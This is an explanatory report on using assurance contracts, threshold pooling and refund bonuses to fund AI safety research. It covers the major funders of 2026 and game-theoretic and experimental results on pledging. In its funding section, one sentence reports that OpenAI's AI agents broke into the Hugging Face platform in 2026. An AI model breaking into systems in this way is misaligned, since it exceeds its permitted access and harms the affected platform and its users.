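# Assurance contracts and threshold pooling for funding AI safety research

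## Who funds AI safety research and how good projects can go unfunded

Assurance contracts and threshold pooling are ways for several donors to pay for one thing together. Under an assurance contract, each donor pledges a sum, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach a stated threshold by a deadline. If the pledges fall short, the donors keep their money or get it back. Threshold pooling puts a similar condition on a common fund, which can open or spend money only once commitments reach a stated total.

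AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or aims their makers never intended. The companies that build the systems do much of it. The rest happens in non-profit institutes, universities and small independent teams, many of which depend on donations. Redwood Research, for example, received a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, and was one of two outside investigators OpenAI brought in when its own AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Whether assurance contracts or threshold pooling would help such groups depends on who their donors are, how many they have, and what stops those donors from giving now.

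### The funders at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety research. It researches and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These commitments can take several years to pay out.

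Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, still held about $10 billion as of November, according to a survey of AI philanthropists in Observer, and Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. Coefficient can fund very large projects by itself. The Observer survey reports that it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests.

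Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other individual donor named most often. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several evaluators judge the applicants and an algorithm turns their judgements into recommended grants. The much smaller funders listed in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a directory on the Effective Altruism Forum, include one that has made grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects since 2017, and a training organisation that only began making grants in 2026.

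The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, is richer than any of these funders and newer to the work. It holds a 26 percent stake in the company, worth around $130 billion. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, after promising $25 billion with no time frame in October 2025, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Only part of the $1 billion is for safety. It will be split between health research, jobs, mental health and an "AI resilience" programme, which includes model safety, tools for young users and preparedness for biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 the foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in all, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded and $950,000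 for research at the University of California, Berkeley.

Government funding is the hardest to quantify, and its role varies widely between countries. In China, the state is almost the only funder. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work there has almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires, because the rules on philanthropy make independent organisations hard to fund. A pledging scheme for private donors would have little money to pool there.

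Each funder's share of the total is hard to state precisely. The best rough guide is *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, in which Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this kind of grantmaking and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, soon more than $1 billion. Comparing this with Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 suggests that one organisation provided a very large part of the money, quite possibly most of it. The two figures come from different counts, so they don't seem to support a more exact estimate. The number of grantmakers is arguably as important as the sums, because 30 to 60 people can mostly just talk to one another, unlike thousands of strangers on a crowdfunding page.

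### What Anthropic's listing changes

Many shareholders and staff of AI companies may soon join this small group of donors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund may matter less to safety researchers outside the company than its size suggests. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wholly own the fund, and that the company says much of its public-benefit work, including its safety research, will continue in-house. The fund is for other kinds of giving. Anthropic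 has suggested using it to address AI's effects on the labour market, and has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Most of that money will come later, because they cannot sell the bulk of their stock until November 2027, 365 days after the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

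Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees can give sooner, and the company matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. An earlier scheme for early hires put in three dollars for each dollar an employee gave. Olson reports that, according to the company, roughly half its employees take part in donation matching. Employees could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first quarterly results. From then on, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. According to KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a release schedule consistent with this, though it predates an increase in the size of the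 offer. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares held by various insiders, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by about mid-May.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects about $40 billion a year in new American giving from AI wealth, but this figure covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI will go public. Global health and animal charities are also seeking money from the same donors.

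It's also unclear how many new decision-makers there will be. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two expected main vehicles for the new money. If so, the number of donors could grow enormously while the number of people deciding on grants hardly grows. But Berger has said that he doesn't expect Coefficient to dominate, and that there is a lot of room for other organisations.

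The funders' fortunes also seem likely to rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies, are heavily exposed to the value of AI firms, and he asks how likely an 80 percent crash is within two years. Even without a crash, prices move quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A donor who budgets in shares may find it awkward to promise a fixed sum in dollars.

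### Why safety research is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who didn't pay. Published safety research fits this definition fairly well. Once a team publishes a way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, any laboratory can use it without preventing others from doing the same. Funders are ultimately paying for a lower chance of disaster, which benefits every other funder too, whether or not they contributed.

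This is one reason to expect that too little safety research will be done. Tuna made a related point at Stanford in 2026, saying that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentive to deploy it safely. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. The same is true of a foundation if it counts only what its own money could have done elsewhere.

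AI safety research doesn't fit the public goods model perfectly. A company can keep its findings to itself, in which case they are not a public good. A funder may also get benefits from a grant that its rivals don't, such as credit, early access to results, and a say in what the recipient studies next. Textbook models tend to leave out these private reasons to pay, which might be quite strong for a donor who is new to the field and wants a reputation in it.

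### Free-riding, coordination failure and disagreement

Suppose an institute sends a proposal to several funders and none of them pays. There are at least three explanations, and pledging mechanisms can help with only two of them.

One reason good projects can go unfunded is free-riding, which means holding back money for something one values because one expects others to pay for it. A philanthropist can have unselfish reasons for doing this. For example, a donor might be considering a $3 million gift to an institute that needs $10 million, when a much larger funder will cover whatever is missing. If the donor gives, the large funder gives $7 million instead of $10 million. The institute's budget is the same either way, and the donor has in effect given the large funder $3 million to spend on something else.

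Economists would call this displacement, meaning that one funder's gift causes another to give less to the same recipient. Donors often call it funging. A donor who expects it has a legitimate reason to save the $3 million for a project that the large funder would never support.

How bad this is depends on how much the funders agree about what else to fund. If the donor were just as happy with the large funder's next-best grant as with its own, it would lose nothing from displacement, and neither funder would have a reason to leave the project for the other to fund. Philanthropists free-ride when they disagree about those other grants, because each wants the other to pay for this project so that it can spend its own money where it prefers.

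Large funders do plan around each other's money, and expecting others to give can also lead a funder to spend sooner rather than hold back. In November 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures added $3.5 billion to their commitments to the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One reason, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, was that they expected much more money from other funders in the coming years, so it made sense to spend sooner and build up projects for later donors to support. These commitments were for global health, but AI safety funders presumably make similar guesses about future funding.

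The next explanation is coordination failure, in which a project goes unfunded because of what each potential funder expects the others to do, even though all of them would gain from it. Free-riding can lead to this if everyone leaves the others to pay. But coordination failure can also happen without free-riding, when each funder is willing to pay a fair share and holds back only because it doubts that the others will contribute.

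Finally, the funders may disagree about whether the project is any good. The LessWrong forum post *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out one grantmaker's rule of backing only work that might help delay or avert "unaligned superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people and with aims that conflict with theirs. A proposal to make today's chatbots more polite would probably get nothing from that grantmaker, however many other donors had signed up. A pledging mechanism can't fix this, and probably shouldn't. But disagreement only rules out a project when the funders' valuations add up to less than its cost. If the project costs $10 million and two funders value it at $8 million and $1 million, they are right, by their own estimates, not to fund it. If they value it at $8 million and $3 million, they could still split the cost in a way that leaves both better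 off.

Projects can also go unfunded because grantmakers are short of staff or because few good projects are ready to start. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in a forum comment no later than March 2025 that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited his team's giving too much, and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Better pledges don't help if nobody has read a proposal or written one. Favaloro's account may be out of date, because Coefficient's commitments have roughly tripled since 2025, but it's a reason not to assume that every funding gap comes from donors waiting for each other.

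### One institute, two funders

An example shows how the two solvable problems differ. An institute needs $10 million for a research programme and can't produce anything useful with less. Two philanthropic funders, A and B, each value the programme at $8 million. This means the programme would do as much good as $8 million spent on the funder's next-best grants, so each would pay at most that much.

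Together they value the programme at $16 million, which is $6 million more than it costs. But neither will pay alone, because spending $10 million on something worth $8 million is a loss of $2 million. The natural answer is for each to give $5 million and come out $3 million ahead. Suppose each must decide without knowing what the other will do, and that the institute spends whatever it receives, so that a lone $5 million is gone with nothing to show for it. The gains and losses, in millions of dollars, are then:

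| | B gives $5 million | B gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A gives $5 million | A +3, B +3 | A −5, B 0 |
| A gives nothing | A 0, B −5 | A 0, B 0 |

A does best by giving if B gives, since a gain of 3 beats a gain of 0, and by giving nothing if B gives nothing. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both give and one where neither does, and which one happens depends on what each funder expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will give. A should give only if 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, which requires *p* to be above 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Two funders who each see a 60 percent chance that the other will give would both stay out, although both want the programme to happen and neither is trying to make the other pay for it.

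This is an assurance problem. What each funder lacks is assurance that its money won't go in alone, and a promise to return the money if the other doesn't pay would remove the loss of 5 that keeps it out. (They may still haggle, since any split in which neither pays more than $8 million leaves both at least no worse off.)

Now raise the values to $12 million each and leave the cost at $10 million. Either funder would now pay the whole bill if it had to, and would gain $2 million by doing so. But it would gain the full $12 million if the other paid. Suppose each can either offer to pay or wait, and that they split the bill if both offer:

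| | B offers to pay | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A offers to pay | A +7, B +7 | A +2, B +12 |
| A waits | A +12, B +2 | A 0, B 0 |

A now does best by waiting if B is going to pay, because 12 is more than 7, and by paying if B is going to wait. With *p* again as the chance that B pays, paying brings A 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and waiting brings it 12*p*, so A should pay only if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. When the funders valued the programme at $8 million, each would pay only if it was fairly sure the other would too, but at $12 million that confidence leads each to wait.

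Each funder is waiting because it would rather the other went first, and the institute may lose its staff or a year of work in the meantime. Game theorists often model such a standoff as a war of attrition. Promising a refund wouldn't help, because neither funder is afraid of losing its money.

It is unclear which of the two problems is more common in AI safety, but the distribution of funders gives some evidence. If a large funder values a project at more than its cost and there is no comparable funder, it can simply pay for the project, as Coefficient seems to have done with Resolution. Assurance problems are more likely for projects that no single funder values enough to fund alone, perhaps because they are very expensive or fall outside the largest funder's interests. Waiting problems require at least two funders who would each pay the full cost. There have been few such pairs so far,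 but money from Anthropic and OpenAI could create many more.

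## The basic assurance contract: pledge, threshold, refund

The two funders who valued a $10 million programme at $8 million each would both stay out unless they were more than 62.5 percent sure of each other. An assurance contract tries to get their money in without that confidence. It works like this:

1. An organiser announces the project, the threshold, the deadline and the rule for any excess money. Usually the threshold is what the project costs.
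2. Until the deadline, each funder pledges as much as it likes, or nothing. It may pay the money into an account that the organiser can't yet touch, or just sign a promise.
3. At the deadline the organiser adds up the pledges.
4. If they reach the threshold, the organiser collects the money and the project goes ahead. If they don't, the organiser cancels the pledges and returns any deposits.
5. If the pledges come to more than the threshold, the organiser applies the rule for excess money, which might mean returning it or spending it on a bigger project.

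Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, describe a 1995 case in which the Niagara Mohawk Power Company invited customers in upstate New York to pay an extra fixed fee on their electricity bills for twelve months. The company would build an environmentally friendly energy project if enough customers joined, and otherwise would drop the plan and refund the fees. Manifund, a website where donors fund AI safety and other projects, lets applicants set a minimum that works similarly.

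### The contract as a game

Let *vᵢ* be the value that funder *i* puts on the project, *cᵢ* its pledge and *C* the cost of the project, which is also the threshold. Then:

- If the pledges sum to at least *C*, the project goes ahead and funder *i* gains *vᵢ* − *cᵢ*.
- If they sum to less than *C*, funder *i* gains nothing and loses nothing.

Without the refund, funder *i* would lose *cᵢ* whenever the pledges fell short.

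For the two funders who could each give $5 million or nothing, the refund makes pledging worthwhile if there is any chance that the other will pledge too.

That example fixes the size of the pledge in advance, but real funders also choose how much to pledge, and this choice causes most of the remaining problems. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, add another complication: on a website, funders arrive at different times and can see how much is still missing. Most of the theory covers the simplest version, in which everyone pledges at once.

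### Three funders and a $10 million project

Suppose a project costs $10 million, and funders 1, 2 and 3 value it at $5 million, $4 million and $3 million. Together they value it at $12 million, so funding it would leave them $2 million better off in total.

No two of the funders would pay for the project without the third. Funders 1 and 2 value it at $9 million between them, funders 1 and 3 at $8 million, and funders 2 and 3 at $7 million. Each funder is therefore pivotal, meaning that the pledges would miss the threshold without that funder. So none can save money by leaving the other two to fund the project.

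Suppose they pledge $4.5 million, $3.5 million and $2 million, exactly $10 million in total. Funder 3 gains $1 million. If it cut its pledge by $100,000, the total would be $9.9 million, the organiser would refund everyone, and funder 3 would lose its $1 million gain by trying to save $100,000. If it pledged more, it would pay more for the same project. The same is true of funders 1 and 2, so no funder can do better by changing its pledge while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

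Any other split of exactly $10 million is also an equilibrium, as long as no funder pays more than the project is worth to it. Funder 1 could pay from $3 million to $5 million, funder 2 from $2 million to $4 million, and funder 3 from $1 million to $3 million. Equal shares of $3.33 million are not an equilibrium, because funder 3 values the project at only $3 million. The contract doesn't determine which split occurs, so funders who know one another may still have to bargain over their shares.

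Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium. If funders 2 and 3 pledge nothing, funder 1 would have to pledge the full $10 million to fund a project it values at $5 million.

The campaign can also stall short of its threshold. Suppose the pledges are $4 million, $3 million and $2 million, which leaves the total $1 million short. Any of the three funders could fill the gap, but it would then pay as much as the project is worth to it and gain nothing. A smaller gap wouldn't be stable, because at least one funder could fill it and still come out ahead. In general, with *n* funders, the smallest shortfall that can be an equilibrium is the total surplus divided by *n* − 1. With a surplus of $2 million, two funders can only stall if they are at least $2 million short, while 21 funders can stall $100,000 short. Having few funders therefore seems to be an advantage in this respect, at least if they know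 what the others have pledged and can still change their minds.

### What the refund removes and what it leaves

The refund removes the risk of paying toward a project that doesn't raise enough to go ahead. Others may still pledge too little, in which case everyone keeps their money and the research doesn't happen.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, compared the rules with and without a refund when each person can give only a fixed amount or nothing. Under both rules there is an equilibrium in which exactly the required number of people contribute. The refund doesn't eliminate any equilibrium in which people choose without randomizing, and it can add some. For example, if a project needs three of five funders to give and only one does, that funder would lose money without a refund and so would withdraw. With a refund, the funder has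 no reason to withdraw, and none of the other four can complete the project alone, so this failure is also an equilibrium.

Palfrey and Rosenthal's other main result is more favourable to refunds. It concerns equilibria in which each person contributes with some probability, as people might when they can't tell who else will contribute. For every such equilibrium without a refund, there is a corresponding one with a refund in which more people contribute on average. These equilibria disappear as the number of players grows large, so the benefit is limited to smaller groups.

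### When failure is implausible

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, went further and argued that the failed equilibria aren't credible. Their example is a group deciding whether to pay for a streetlight, under the same rules as above. They proved that if the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the group pays for it in every equilibrium that passes a plausibility test. The group never pays for a light worth less than it costs, so the contract also screens out projects that aren't worth the money.

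More exactly, the theorem is that the outcomes of the "undominated perfect equilibria" are the same as the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group of participants could improve on by acting on its own. For the three funders, the core contains every outcome in which they fund the project, pay exactly $10 million in total, and each pay no more than the project is worth to them.

The plausibility test, or refinement, has two parts. Bagnoli and Lipman first rule out dominated pledges, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Pledging as much as the project is worth to the donor is dominated, because the donor gains nothing whether or not the campaign succeeds, while a slightly smaller pledge sometimes leaves the donor better off.

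If two funders, A and B, each value a $10 million programme at $8 million, A knows that B will pledge less than $8 million. A pledge of $2 million or less from A therefore can't succeed, so A may as well pledge more. B reasons the same way. Once both have pledged more than $2 million, either would gain by filling the remaining gap, so failure isn't stable.

With three or more funders, the other part of the refinement also matters. A funder's pledge must still be its best choice when each of the others has a tiny chance of slipping and pledging an unintended amount. In the stuck campaign with pledges of $4 million, $3 million and $2 million, funders 2 and 3 would both have to slip to fill the $1 million gap, because nobody pledges its full value even by mistake. But if funder 1 raised its pledge to just under $5 million, one slip would be enough. When slips are rare, one is far more likely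 than two. The stuck campaign therefore fails the test, because funder 1 does better by raising its pledge, even though it gains less if the campaign succeeds.

A grantmaker seems unlikely to add almost $1 million to a pledge for this reason, but a looser version of the argument is more believable. A funder who isn't sure what the others will do can see that a very low pledge guarantees failure, and that a higher one costs nothing unless the project goes ahead.

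Bagnoli and Lipman also make what they call "a very strong assumption", that all participants know how much the others value the public good. They note that slight uncertainty about these values matters little, because the slightly uncertain game has an equilibrium close to each efficient one. The assumption may be more realistic for a few dozen AI safety grantmakers than for a town, since grantmakers can read each other's past grants. But they won't know each other's values to the nearest million, and a funder that expects to be asked for more if it sounds keen has a reason to understate its interest.

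Bagnoli and Lipman's simple result also applies to projects that happen in full or not at all. Suppose two funders each value a first study at $1 million and a follow-up at $0.7 million, and the studies cost $1 million and $1.3 million. Both are worth doing, since the funders together value them at $2 million and $1.4 million. But if a single campaign collects the full $2.3 million, at least one funder must pay more than $1 million. If that funder cut its pledge by $1 million, the remaining $1.3 million would still cover the first study, and it would lose only the follow-up, which it values at $0.7 million. Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising the money in rounds, with the organiser asking for the next study only once the funders have covered the one before. Their proof for this version needs a stricter equilibrium refinement.

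### When funders don't know each other's values

Suppose funder 1, which values the $10 million project at $5 million, thinks the others' pledges are equally likely to total any amount between $4 million and $8 million. If it pledges its full $5 million, the campaign has a 75 percent chance of success, but funder 1 gains nothing even if it succeeds. If it pledges *c* million (with *c* between 2 and 5), the chance of success is (*c* − 2)/4 and its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is (5 − *c*)(*c* − 2)/4. The expected gain is highest at a pledge of $3.5 million, where the chance of success is only 37.5 percent.

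So a funder that wants the project to go ahead, and would get its money back if it didn't, still has good reason to pledge well below what the project is worth to it. The other funders are presumably doing the same. Each accepts a lower chance of success in order to pay less if the project goes ahead. The refund can't help with this because it only protects them from losing money if the project doesn't go ahead.

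Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed how severe this problem can be in a large group. In their model, everyone must agree to a decision, and each person's value for it is private and independent of the others' values. As the group grows, the probability that it agrees when agreeing is efficient approaches zero. This happens even in an example where everyone knows that agreeing is efficient. Roughly, each person in a large group has little effect on the outcome and so has little reason to admit to a high value.

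This result limits what anyone can expect from an assurance contract among thousands of strangers. Its implications for AI safety are less clear, because it describes what happens as the number of contributors grows without limit, and a given project may have only three or four plausible funders. It also assumes independent values, but funders who read the same research and consult the same experts probably have correlated values. If Anthropic's staff start to give as thousands of separate small donors, the result will become more relevant.

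### Laboratory tests of the refund

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, tested the refund directly. Students in groups of ten each received ten tokens per round, exchangeable for Canadian dollars at the end, and privately chose how many to contribute. Everyone in the group received a reward if the total reached a threshold, set at 25, 50 or 75 tokens depending on the session. When a group missed the threshold, its members got their tokens back in some sessions and lost them in others. Most groups played 25 rounds, and a few played 14.

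The table counts the rounds in which groups reached the threshold. It leaves out reward levels that Cadsby and Maynes tested with only one of the two rules, to keep the comparison roughly fair.

| Threshold (the group holds 100 tokens) | Successful rounds, no refund | Successful rounds, refund |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 28 of 78 (36%) | 26 of 64 (41%) |
| 50 tokens | 34 of 239 (14%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
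| 75 tokens | 6 of 75 (8%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The refund made little difference when the threshold was low and a large one when it was high. This makes sense, because people have to risk more of what they have to meet a high threshold. Cadsby and Maynes conclude that raising the threshold makes success less likely only when there is no refund. Even with a refund, the raw success rate fell as the threshold rose, but only eleven sessions had a refund, so it's hard to know how much to read into that.

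Even with the refund, groups failed more often than they succeeded, but their failures looked quite different. With a threshold of 75 tokens and a reward of 10 tokens each, the group without a refund contributed 15 tokens on average and had almost stopped contributing by the last round. One of the groups with a refund averaged 72 tokens but reached the threshold in only 2 of its 25 rounds. The refund kept people contributing, but each left the last few tokens to somebody else.

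In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2000) combined the results of earlier experiments and ran new ones. They found that people also contribute more when the "step return" is higher. The step return is the project's total value to the group divided by its cost. Cadsby and Maynes's results fit this pattern. With a refund and a threshold of 50, their groups succeeded in 7 of 25 rounds when the step return was 1.5, and in 15 when it was 6.

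The three funders in the example have a step return of only 1.2. In Cadsby and Maynes's data, the closest cases with a refund are the two groups with a threshold of 75, a reward of 10 and a step return of 1.33. One group succeeded in 2 of 25 rounds and the other in 3. If philanthropists behaved like these students, a contract for a project barely worth its cost would usually fail.

The basic contract may do worse outside the laboratory. Most of these groups played the same game many times, whereas a research institute may run only one campaign. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played only once and coordination often failed. Across a range of threshold levels and refund rates, thresholds imposed by the experimenters at best had no effect and often made things worse.

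Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran an experiment that was closer to a real campaign. Ten people, each with a private value for the project, had two minutes to pledge and could watch the total rise. The experiment mainly tested refund bonuses, which are payments to pledgers when a campaign fails, but it also included campaigns with a plain refund. Every project was worth well over its cost, but campaigns with few early pledges still failed, typically by a large margin.

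In Cason and colleagues' theory, a slow start shouldn't matter if people respond only to the money at stake, because early pledgers can get their money back and so risk no more than late ones. The likely reason people hold back after a slow start is that they take it as a sign that others are free-riding.

The students in Cadsby and Maynes's sessions, however, chose privately and couldn't arrange who would supply the last few tokens, whereas AI safety funders can phone each other. A campaign stuck at $9.8 million out of $10 million seems much easier to rescue when the organiser can ring three people to ask for the rest. The experiments therefore probably overstate the risk of near misses among a few funders who know one another. They are a better guide to what might happen with many new donors.

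### Excess money

Suppose the three funders pledge $4.4 million, $3.85 million and $2.75 million, a total of $11 million. The organiser could return the extra $1 million in proportion to the pledges, which would reduce the funders' bills to $4 million, $3.5 million and $2.5 million. It could let the institute spend the extra money on more research. Or the money could go to something the funders don't care about, which they would consider a waste.

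Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem holds when funders lose the excess, and under any refund scheme where pledging $1 more never increases a funder's refund by more than $1. A proportional refund meets this condition, but giving the entire excess to the largest pledger does not, because a funder could overtake its rival by pledging $1 more and receive, say, $1 million more in refunds.

Marks and Croson tested the three options in groups of five who played 25 rounds, always with a full refund if the group missed the threshold. Each person had 55 tokens worth one cent each, and everyone received 50 cents if the group reached the threshold of 125 tokens. When the excess was lost, each token beyond the threshold cost its contributor one cent. When the excess bought more of the good, everyone in the group got back 0.4 cents per extra token, so each one cost its contributor a net 0.6 cents.

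Groups contributed exactly the threshold amount significantly more often when they lost any excess than under either of the other rules. Their contributions also varied least under that rule, and most when the excess bought more of the good. This is probably because people have less reason to trim their pledges when the extra money still benefits them.

Marks and Croson use this to explain why two earlier experiments got such different results. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) found that groups' contributions exactly met the threshold 54 percent of the time. In the most comparable sessions run by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), only 3 percent of outcomes were equilibria. The experiments differed in group size, earnings, instructions and what the players knew, but Marks and Croson argue that the excess rule was the main cause. Bagnoli and McKee's players lost any contributions above the threshold,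 while in Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's sessions the excess bought more of the good. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that competition between groups may also have influenced the 54 percent figure, because Bagnoli and McKee had several groups playing at once.

The 3 percent excludes groups that raised more than they needed, so it isn't a success rate. A group that raises $11 million for a $10 million project has funded it, but isn't in equilibrium, because somebody could have paid less. A research institute that can put the extra $1 million to good use is much better off than if it had ended up $200,000 short. An organiser who cares mainly about reaching the threshold might therefore prefer to return the excess or spend it on more research, so that funders don't worry about wasting money by pledging generously. But the figures on exact hits don't show whether either rule makes a campaign more likely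 to succeed.

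## Refund bonuses: paying pledgers when a campaign fails

With a plain refund, a funder who expects the campaign to fail gains nothing by pledging, so even a small cost, such as a lawyer's fee for reading the agreement, can deter the funder. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed giving everyone who pledged a refund plus a bonus if the campaign misses its threshold. He called this a dominant assurance contract because, in his model, pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning a person's best choice whatever the others do.

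### Why pledging can pay either way

Take the two funders, A and B, who each value a $10 million programme at $8 million. The organiser asks each for exactly $5 million and needs both. It also promises $500,000 to a funder who pledges when the other doesn't. The gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B pledges | B doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A pledges | A +3, B +3 | A +0.5, B 0 |
| A doesn't pledge | A 0, B +0.5 | A 0, B 0 |

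A gains 3 by pledging if B also pledges, 0.5 by pledging if B doesn't, and nothing by staying out. So A should pledge whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both then pledge, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a smaller example, in which a man pledges $80 toward something worth $100 to him. He collects a bonus if the campaign fails and ends up $20 better off if it succeeds.

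In both examples the project can't happen without the funder in question. Suppose that a third funder, C, also values the programme at $8 million, and the organiser needs any two of the three to pledge. If B and C both pledge, A gains $8 million by staying out. It would gain only $4.67 million by joining them, even if the organiser returned the unneeded $5 million in equal shares, so pledging is no longer dominant. Cason and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they describe pledging as dominant in Tabarrok's scheme when the group is homogeneous and every contribution is necessary.

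The bonus still prevents the outcome in which nobody pledges, because if nobody else pledged, any one funder would pledge to collect the bonus. But each of the three would like to be the one who doesn't pay. Suppose they can't agree who that is, each pledges with the same probability, and any excess money is lost. In equilibrium, each pledges 56 percent of the time and the campaign succeeds 59 percent of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 55 and 57 percent, so the bonus hardly affects this kind of free-riding.

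### A bonus proportional to the pledge

A fixed pledge also works poorly when funders value a project differently. Suppose Funders 1, 2 and 3 value their $10 million project at $5 million, $4 million and $3 million. They can't split the cost equally, because each share would be about $3.3 million, more than the project is worth to Funder 3. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) lets people choose their own pledges and makes the bonus proportional to the pledge.

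Let *r* be the bonus rate. If the pledges total exactly $10 million, funder *i* gains *vᵢ* − *cᵢ*. By cutting its pledge by one dollar it could make the campaign fail and collect almost *rcᵢ* instead. It therefore prefers success only if

*vᵢ* − *cᵢ* ≥ *rcᵢ*, or equivalently *cᵢ* ≤ *vᵢ*/(1 + *r*).

This puts a limit on what each funder will pay. The limits must add up to at least the cost of the project, *C*. If *V* is the project's total value to the funders, this requires *V*/(1 + *r*) ≥ *C*, so

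*r* ≤ *V*/*C* − 1.

For the three funders, the highest workable rate is 12/10 − 1, or 20 percent. The table shows the most each funder would pay, in millions of dollars, at different rates.

| Bonus rate | Funder 1 | Funder 2 | Funder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| 10% | 4.55 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 10.91 |
| 20% | 4.17 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 9.60 |

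With a 10 percent bonus, the split of $4.5 million, $3.5 million and $2 million still works. Funder 1 gains $500,000 if the project goes ahead and would get a bonus of about $450,000 if it made the campaign fail. But failure is no longer stable. While the total is well short, any funder can increase its bonus by pledging more, so the total climbs. When the total is a dollar short, at least one funder must be pledging less than its limit, since the limits add up to $10.91 million, and that funder does better by supplying the last dollar.

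With a 25 percent bonus, funder 1 would still gain $500,000 from success but could get about $1.125 million from failure. Changing the split doesn't help, because the three would pay at most $9.6 million in total, so at least one of them always prefers the bonus. The campaign can then fall a dollar short, and whoever promised the bonuses would owe almost $2.5 million.

With a bonus of exactly 20 percent, only one split of the cost works, and each funder pays five-sixths of what the project is worth to it. Economists call such shares Lindahl prices because they are proportional to how much each person values the good. Zubrickas also found a single equilibrium at a specific level of reward in an earlier working paper, *The provision point mechanism with reward money*. At least in theory, a bonus can therefore settle how funders divide the cost as well as get the project funded.

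In practice nobody knows *V*. Suppose the organiser believes the project is worth $12 million to the funders and offers 15 percent, but it's really worth $11 million. The highest workable rate is then 10 percent, so the bonus is too generous and a worthwhile project fails. It seems safer to choose a rate well below the estimated limit, though that leaves little to offer when a project is worth only slightly more than it costs.

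A bonus also doesn't stop funders from pledging cautiously. When funder 1 was unsure how much the others would pledge, its best pledge with a plain refund was $3.5 million. A 10 percent bonus lowers that slightly, to $3.45 million, because failure is less bad for the funder. If the funder were more pessimistic about the others' pledges, the bonus would raise its best pledge.

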